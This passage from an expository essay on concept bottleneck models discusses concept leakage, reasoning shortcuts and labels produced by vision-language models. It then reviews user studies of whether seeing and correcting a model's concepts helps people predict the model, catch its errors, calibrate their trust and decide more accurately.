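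Masking gave much better results on these drawings. In a seven-layer model, covering a shape changed the value of that shape's concept by 0.50, while covering a different shape changed it by 0.05. So the model mostly used the right part of an ordinary drawing, although a program could construct pictures that misled it.

On the bird photographs, this difference almost disappeared. Covering the relevant part of the bird changed the concept's value by 0.113, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. The model could still predict the tail's colour when the tail was hidden. Raman and colleagues attributed this to the visible body and head. The gap was even smaller for three newer kinds of concept-based model.

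The labels probably explain much of this. Every bird of a species has the same labels, so a model that recognises the species from the head can also predict the labelled tail colour.

*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) tested whether better data would help. The task was to name the poker hand in a picture of three playing cards, with each card as a concept. In two versions of the data, the cards appeared in many combinations. For most concepts in these versions, 70% to 80% of the positive contribution came from the right card.

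In a third version, each type of hand always consisted of the same three cards, and the model relied much less on the right card to predict most concepts. The Two and Four of Hearts, for example, only ever appeared together, so the model had no way to learn which was which. Testing on similar pictures did not reveal the problem, because this version had the highest concept accuracy of the three, at 99.99%, compared with 99.91% and 99.93% for the others.

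The results for chest x-rays were less clear. At most about 40% of the positive contribution fell inside the areas radiologists had outlined. Varied combinations of findings helped with some concepts but not others.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

The models in these experiments learned from concept labels. A model given only the task's labels and a rule that connects concepts to those labels has to learn the concepts without concept labels. It can then learn a reasoning shortcut, in which it predicts the task's labels accurately and follows the rule, but its concepts have the wrong meanings.

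Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A model that mistakes each for the other still stops whenever it should. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the model in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency, because it would then drive on when there were pedestrians in the road.

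In its simplest form, the definition needs three symbols. Let g be the true concept values in a picture, α(g) the model's values for them, and β the rule that turns concept values into a label. The model has a reasoning shortcut if:

- α(g) ≠ g for at least one possible g
- β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

A small case with handwritten digits shows how this happens. The model sees pairs of digits and learns only from their sums. There are two training examples: a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The model could read the digits like this:

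| True digit | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reading | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Its sums are 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Both labels are right and every digit is wrong.

Two new pairs would help: a 5 and a 5 with the label 10, and a 5 and a 3 with the label 8. More pictures of the original two pairs would not. If the model reads each digit separately and always in the same way, the label 10 forces it to read 5 correctly. It must then read 4 correctly to get 9, 3 correctly to get 8, and 2 correctly to get 5.

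Another option is to add a second task that uses the same concepts. Marconato and colleagues suggest giving the model the products (20 and 6) as well as the sums. They state that only the correct reading then remains, but in the two original examples the model could still swap 4 with 5 and 2 with 3, because neither sums nor products depend on the order of the digits. A third label for whether the first digit is larger than the second would rule out the swap.

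The definition also shows that the "grey" unit and the driving model have different problems. The "grey" unit fails only on small grey objects and large colourful ones, which its data lacks. The driving model's mistake can stay hidden even if its data contains every combination of pedestrians and red lights, because the rule treats the two concepts the same way.

Experiments confirm that training often leads to shortcuts. In an example with playing cards, *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026) gives each card a value by multiplying a number for its rank by a number for its suit. The 3 of Clubs and the 2 of Spades are both worth 6, so a model can confuse them without changing the result. Five training runs reached the same accuracy on the task but differed widely in how accurately they identified the cards. The problem didn't occur when every card had its own value.

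In most concept bottleneck models, the label predictor also has to learn the rule that maps concepts to labels, so a model can combine wrong concepts with a wrong rule and still label its training data correctly. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that has to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. Its training data includes even-even, odd-odd and odd-even pairs, but no even-odd pairs. The model can reduce each digit to 0 (even) or 1 (odd) and subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but it gives −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one, where the correct answer is 1.

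Bortolotti and colleagues say a model has learned the intended concepts if each of its concepts corresponds to exactly one true concept and its label predictor accounts for any renaming. The concepts' names and order can differ from the ones people use. Models often failed to meet this standard in the team's experiments, even with several remedies combined.

Espinosa Zarlenga notes that shortcuts are a problem for neural networks in general, and Verghese and colleagues describe leakage as one form of this problem. But the units in a concept-based model also have names, and people may believe that those names are accurate.

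### Concepts labelled by vision-language models

Because human labels are expensive, many developers now get concept labels from vision-language models, which relate images to text. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares three such designs with expert labels on three datasets. The automatic labels sometimes differed considerably from the experts', even when experts had written the concept descriptions. Many correct predictions relied on poor concepts, and task performance was not strongly correlated with concept quality.

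*Concepts Worth Having* (2026) gives figures for a set of computer-drawn scenes called Shapes3D. The scores are F1, for which 1 is perfect.

| Source of the concept labels | Task | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| All the human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.71% of the human labels | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Vision-language model (the design with the best task score) | 0.96 | 0.57 |

The automatic labels lead to better task scores than the small set of human labels, but much worse concepts. The three designs that Debole and colleagues tested get their labels from CLIP or Grounding DINO. The best models of 2026 are far stronger and would probably label pictures more accurately. But even perfect labels for "grey" couldn't have corrected the unit that detects size, because they would match size in every picture in its collection.

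### What would rule out a mismatch

The most direct remedy is to train on data in which the concepts vary independently. Raman and colleagues found that concept values depended less on the rest of the picture when the training data contained more combinations of concepts. But training data can rarely cover every combination, because ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations and the 112 bird attributes have more than 10³³.

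Concept labels help most when the rule is ambiguous. Marking the pedestrians in some pictures would show the driving model which concept is which. Sometimes a few labels are enough. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit to establish what each digit looks like. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) also compares new inputs with a few labelled examples.

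According to Marconato and colleagues, one labelled example per concept can leave as few shortcuts as labelling everything, if the concepts form separate clusters in the model's internal space. This condition is hard to meet with photographs of traffic. On a real driving dataset, neither this method nor ordinary concept labels prevented all the shortcuts.

Designers can also limit what the model is able to learn. Suppose a model sees two digits, each 0 or 1, and has to label them as the same or different. If it reads both digits at once, it can mistake any of the four possible pairs for the other pair with the same label and still give the right label. This allows 2⁴ = 16 ways of reading the pairs, 15 of them wrong. If the model has to read each digit separately and in the same way, the only wrong reading left is the one that swaps 0 and 1. For the "grey" unit, a designer could first crop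 every object and scale it to the same size, which would remove most of the information about size.

For some tasks, a proof can rule out shortcuts. The proof assumes that the picture determines the true concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that the model can't be fully certain of a label while it is undecided between concept values that lead to different labels. Under these assumptions, if there are no shortcuts that always replace one set of concept values with another, every model that fits the labels perfectly has the true concepts. The proof applies to ideal training with unlimited data, so a real model may still learn the wrong concepts.

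It can be hard to find out whether that number is zero. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) proved in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* that the problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A natural check is to swap two concept values and see whether all the constraints still hold. If they do, there is a shortcut, but a task can have a shortcut even if every such swap breaks a constraint. Their program does a complete check and, if it finds shortcuts, adds constraints until none are left.

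Developers who have no concept labels can train several models and compare their concepts. If the models make the same task predictions but differ on which inputs count as "pedestrian", the task doesn't determine what "pedestrian" means. Matching concepts are less informative, because all the models may have learned the same mistake. For example, they may all have learned size instead of colour because size is easier to learn.

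People can also ask where in the picture the model finds the concept. This would expose a "hooked beak" unit that responds to branches, but it helps little with the "grey" unit, because an object's colour and size appear in the same part of the picture.

### Whose concept of grey?

People's own concepts also vary. Two people can look at the same blue-grey car and disagree about whether it is grey, so there may be no single human concept for the unit to match. In that case, a unit can match only a particular person's use of a word or a particular set of labels.

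In the x-ray data that Furby and colleagues used, for example, a program produced the training labels from radiologists' reports, and the researchers treated findings it marked as uncertain as present. Eight radiologists labeled the test images. A unit that matched the training labels perfectly could therefore disagree with the radiologists, even though both sets of labels use the same names.

The disagreement about the car is a good reason to say whose concept a unit matches, but the unit that detects size matches neither person's. Both people would agree that painting a stone red stops it from being grey and that breaking off a small piece doesn't, so the unit misclassifies the pebble by either person's standard.

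## What do people learn by asking?

A pebble exposes the faulty "grey" unit only if somebody thinks of showing one to the model. Many of the experiments on corrections used simulated people, who never got bored and always knew what to ask. Studies with real people are fewer, and they measure four different things:

- Predicting the model: can a person tell what the model will answer, even when it will be wrong?
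- Finding its errors: can they notice a wrong answer, or a model that relies on something irrelevant?
- Trusting it to the right degree: do they follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong?
- Doing the task better: are they more accurate with the model than without it?

Success on one outcome doesn't guarantee success on another. Someone who knows that a model calls every bird on a branch a parrot can predict its answers without being able to recognise a parrot. Few studies measure several outcomes at once. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found only five that recorded clinicians' performance, attitudes and decisions together.

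### Dermatologists and blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, let people work alongside concept bottleneck models and change the concept values. In one study, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each looked at ten photographs and chose between melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model gave a diagnosis and values for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Participants could change each value with a slider, which immediately updated the model's diagnosis. Half of the participants also saw heat maps. The model correctly diagnosed 88% of its test images but only 70% of those in the study.

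In the other study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack. They played the first game without help, and in the rest a model read the cards and suggested a move. Half of the players had a model that was 98.9% accurate on test data, and the other half had one that was 81.3% accurate. The best move was the one in a published strategy guide, whether or not it won the game. Each half had four groups of 13. One group saw only the suggested move, the second also saw the concepts, the third could also change them, and the fourth also got heat maps.

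The researchers sorted the changes into two kinds. They counted a change as an error correction if the person set a concept once, to nearly 0 or nearly 1, as someone would if they were sure the model had misread the picture. They counted everything else as a feature adjustment, such as moving a slider back and forth to see how sensitive the prediction is. This sorting relies on a guess about people's intentions. If someone sets a correct concept to 0 out of curiosity and then moves on, it counts as an error correction.

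| | Dermatology | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| People who could change concepts | 12 | 52 |
| People who did | 7 | 23 |
| Changes in total | 93 | 243 |
| Error corrections | 48 | 83 |
| Feature adjustments | 45 | 160 |
| Changes that altered the model's answer | 14 | 29 |

People asked very few questions. The published averages imply that the dermatology group changed concepts on about 32 of 120 photographs, and the blackjack players on about 60 moves in 728 games. Most of these changes did not alter the model's answer. This can show a person that a concept has little effect on the answer, but it also suggests that people were asking about concepts the model gave little weight.

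Changing concepts did not clearly make people more accurate. In the dermatology study, those who changed at least one concept were right 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%, which is no real difference among 12 people. In blackjack, just seeing the concepts helped. Players with the better model chose the right move 91.0% of the time when they saw concepts and 84.6% when they saw only the suggestion. With the weaker model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%.

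The sliders added no significant further gain. Among players with the weaker model and no heat maps, those who used the sliders did better than those who didn't (84.3% against 75.7%), but with the better model they did slightly worse (83.8% against 86.6%). Each of these groups had 13 players before being split by slider use, and players chose whether to use the sliders, so more careful players may have been more likely to use them.

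The changes often made the concept values more accurate without improving the model's answers. Only the weaker blackjack model tended to improve. This result is much less encouraging than the one Koh and colleagues got by filling in the true labels.

### Was the trust misplaced?

Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often people agreed with the model. On photographs where they changed no concepts, the dermatology group agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although the model was right only 70% of the time. Where they changed concepts, they agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time. The researchers conclude that people trusted the model too much when they didn't change any concepts, and that changing them brought their trust closer to the right level.

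I don't think the numbers can support this much, for reasons that

 have nothing to do with the small sample. People may have reached for the sliders because they already disagreed with the diagnosis. Agreement above the model's accuracy is also possible without any deference, because people and models can find the same photographs difficult. The dermatology group was right about 78% of the time and the model 70%, so they could have agreed on up to 92% of the photographs by making the same mistakes.

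The paper also reports that agreement rose by almost 13 percentage points after people changed concepts. That figure counts agreement with any diagnosis the model gave along the way. There were only two possible diagnoses, so anyone whose change flipped the model's answer was bound to agree with one of them. Agreement with the final diagnosis was 65.6%, the same as with the original one.

On blackjack moves where players changed concepts, agreement rose from 76.7% with the first suggestion to 83.3% with the last. The researchers warn of over-trust because accuracy improved only with the weaker model. That worry is reasonable for people who don't know the task well, but players with the better model followed it on only about 80% of moves, so most of them would have done better by trusting it more.

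People's ratings of the explanations were little help in judging this. Players who had the better model and saw no concepts rated its explanations 0.74 out of 1, about the same as some groups who could see and change the concepts.

### Emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two much larger studies, with 705 participants in total. One group sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and another told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, chosen so that the model was right on eight. The models used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows, and people could switch them on or off instead of moving a slider.

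| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

People who saw concepts scored only two or three points above the 80% they would have scored by always copying the model. The differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises the group's score for sparrows to 86%, which is just significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049), but excluding them made no significant difference for emails.

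Leaving out the inactive people from one group probably also leaves out some who weren't trying. Bogani and colleagues reply that this can't be the whole explanation, because the email result would then have improved in the same way. Their point is fair, but effort may help more when the concepts are easy to see.

The studies give better evidence that people can find errors. For sparrows, participants changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and only 5% of those it got right. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. On emails the model misclassified, people who saw its concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer.

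The emails were harder partly because their concepts were vague. Two of the researchers labelled the items independently and agreed on 90% of the sparrow concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. A person who "corrects" an email's "operational tone" may just be using the words differently.

### Diagnosing melanoma

Two studies from the German Cancer Research Center compared concept explanations with a plain AI diagnosis. Participants could read the explanations but not change them. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians judged images of moles and melanomas. The model looked for known warning signs and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two.

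Clinicians were 66.2% accurate alone, 72.3% with the model's diagnosis and 73.2% when they also saw the signs it had found. The last increase was not statistically significant, but seeing the signs raised their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the model by 18%. They also agreed with the model's wrong diagnoses somewhat more often (67.9% against 63%), although this difference could be due to chance.

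A year later, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reported a better result. In the study, 76 dermatologists judged 16 images each, and their accuracy rose from 79.9% with the model's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with explanations. This time, the researchers showed only the sign the model was most confident about, which may have made the explanations easier to use.

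The gain was less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. They all saw the images first with only the diagnosis and then with explanations, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the images twice. The new model produced its diagnosis and its warning signs as separate outputs, so the signs it showed were not necessarily the reasons for the diagnosis.

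*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports that 16 clinicians who used an interactive tool without a concept bottleneck also became more confident without becoming clearly more accurate, so the pattern is not limited to concepts. The results are more positive in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of all kinds of explanation, where 23 of the 34 studies that measured decisions found better diagnoses. But at least some of that improvement may come from the AI's answer rather than the explanation. In the study of 116 clinicians, the answer alone added six points and the explanation added less than one.

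### Finding a model's faults

Someone looking for faults in a model has to notice a pattern and realise that it is a bad sign. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested this with 59 people and a simulated AI that judged whether a person near a railway was in danger. To explain each decision, the researchers showed participants five other images that supposedly activated the AI in the same way. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI was apparently using the background, which had nothing to do with the danger.

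Participants rated the AI about the same whether the background stayed constant or varied (55.0 and 53.6 out of 100), even though an instruction video had warned them that images could be too similar. For a relevant feature, the person's distance from the tracks, the ratings were 60.1 and 48.5. Only 5 of the 59 people clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred constant ones.

Müller and Klausing suggest that people judged whether each feature mattered for danger, and ignored the background because it was irrelevant to danger. Some may have noticed the repetition without minding it, since they were asked how well the AI had done its job, not which features it used. Either way, the right examples were on the screen, but most people did not draw the right conclusion from them.

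People do better in some studies where they can explore. In *ConceptExplainer*, Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built a tool for browsing the concepts of an image classifier. It automatically groups similar image patches into concepts and shows how strongly each concept counts for or against a class. Ten people without expertise in deep learning, nine of them computer science students, each used it for about an hour and a half.

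A couple of them discovered without prompting that photographs of real tigers were labeled "tiger cat", a kind of domestic cat. One had wondered why tiger stripes appeared among that class's concepts. But participants also got stuck on concepts whose patches had nothing obvious in common, and they asked questions that the tool couldn't answer, such as why the word "police" counted against "police van". They rated the tool highly. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that they found more than they would have by looking through the photographs.

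*ConceptViz*, which had 12 student participants, describes how one answer led to another question. A user studying a language-model feature for superheroes noticed a second feature close to it. By trying out words, the user found that the second feature responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to traditional heroes such as Hercules. The user had found the second feature through a similarity question, then used a coverage question to correct the obvious guess about what it represented.

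Finding a fault can also help people repair the model. Furby and colleagues describe earlier work in which people chose which concepts to remove from a model after its data had changed. Their choices worked better than random removal and only slightly worse than automatic methods.

### Predicting what the model will do

The most direct test of understanding is to hide the model's answer and ask people to predict it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses 20 such trials and treats success as a minimum requirement, because success doesn't guarantee that people will make better decisions with the model. *VisionLogic* (2025) describes a stricter version. Participants first study images with explanations and the model's answers. They then see new images without explanations and are told to predict the model's answer instead of the correct one. A control group trains without explanations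 to show how much people learn from the answers alone.

This control matters because explanations can make people worse at predicting. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which people who trained with uninformative explanations were worse at predicting a classifier's outputs than people who had none. Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants did only slightly better with lists of concepts than with plain example images.

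Even someone who understands an explanation perfectly may predict a model's behavior badly if the explanation is wrong. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, studied image classifiers that give credit to parts of an object, such as a bird's wing. When they painted over a part, existing models still gave it 75% to 95% of its former credit, because information from the rest of the image had leaked into it. The credit was therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a part disappeared. The correlation between ranking parts by credit and ranking them by the effect of removing them was at most 0.34, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.94 for a new model that processes each part separately.

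Better understanding can also reduce trust, sometimes rightly. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that people who understood a biased model better tended to trust it less, largely because they noticed the bias. In the email and sparrow studies, people who changed concepts were slightly less inclined to say the model could beat a novice. Researchers who count every increase in trust as a success would record both results as failures.

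### Why simulated gains can disappear

Simulated users typically correct concepts one after another until none are left to correct. Real people stop much sooner. In the sparrow study, they made about one change per bird on average and left two thirds of the wrong concepts as they were. Any method that needs many corrections before it helps will therefore look better in a simulation than it does with real people. Correcting only some of the concepts can also make the model's prediction worse, if the remaining errors had been cancelling out the ones the person fixed.

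People also choose their questions unsystematically. They are more likely than a program to pick whatever looks odd, and may try a slider twice and put it back. A program can test every concept, or start with those the model predicts with the least confidence.

The concepts people consider important can also differ from those that affect the model's answer. In the toy bird model, "green feathers" adds the same amount to the scores for parrot and duck, so changing it never changes which scores higher. Someone who recognises parrots by their colour could move that slider repeatedly and conclude that the model doesn't use its concepts. Furby and colleagues think a mismatch like this explains why better concept values did not lead to better answers. They cite an earlier study in which the concepts people picked varied widely and gave worse predictions than those the model identified.

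Corrections should work best when the person making them is the authority on the concepts. The same paper describes a system that recommends documents based on a list of concepts for each user. When users edited the concept values, recommendations became 20% to 47% more accurate than with the initial values. Users know best which topics interest them, whereas a blackjack player can be wrong about the right move and a doctor can be wrong about a skin lesion.

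### When people stop asking

Asking few questions isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a person who has learned that a concept barely affects the prediction has no reason to test it again. Furby and colleagues found that people changed fewer concepts as both studies went on, except for a late increase among the dermatology participants without heat maps. They interpret the decline as a sign that people had formed an idea of how the model behaves.

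In the blackjack results, players made fewer and fewer changes when the model had read the cards correctly, but when it had misread them, those who intervened kept making about two changes per move. This is consistent with players no longer needing to explore and intervening only when there was something to fix. It also counts somewhat against the alternative explanation that they lost interest in the sliders, since bored players would presumably have stopped correcting the errors too.

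Players can see the cards, so they can spot a misread card without having learned anything about how the model turns concepts into moves. To test whether they have learned this, a study would have to hide the model's suggestion towards the end and ask players to predict it. If players who have stopped asking questions predict it well, they have learned how the model behaves, and if they do no better than newcomers, they have probably just lost interest.
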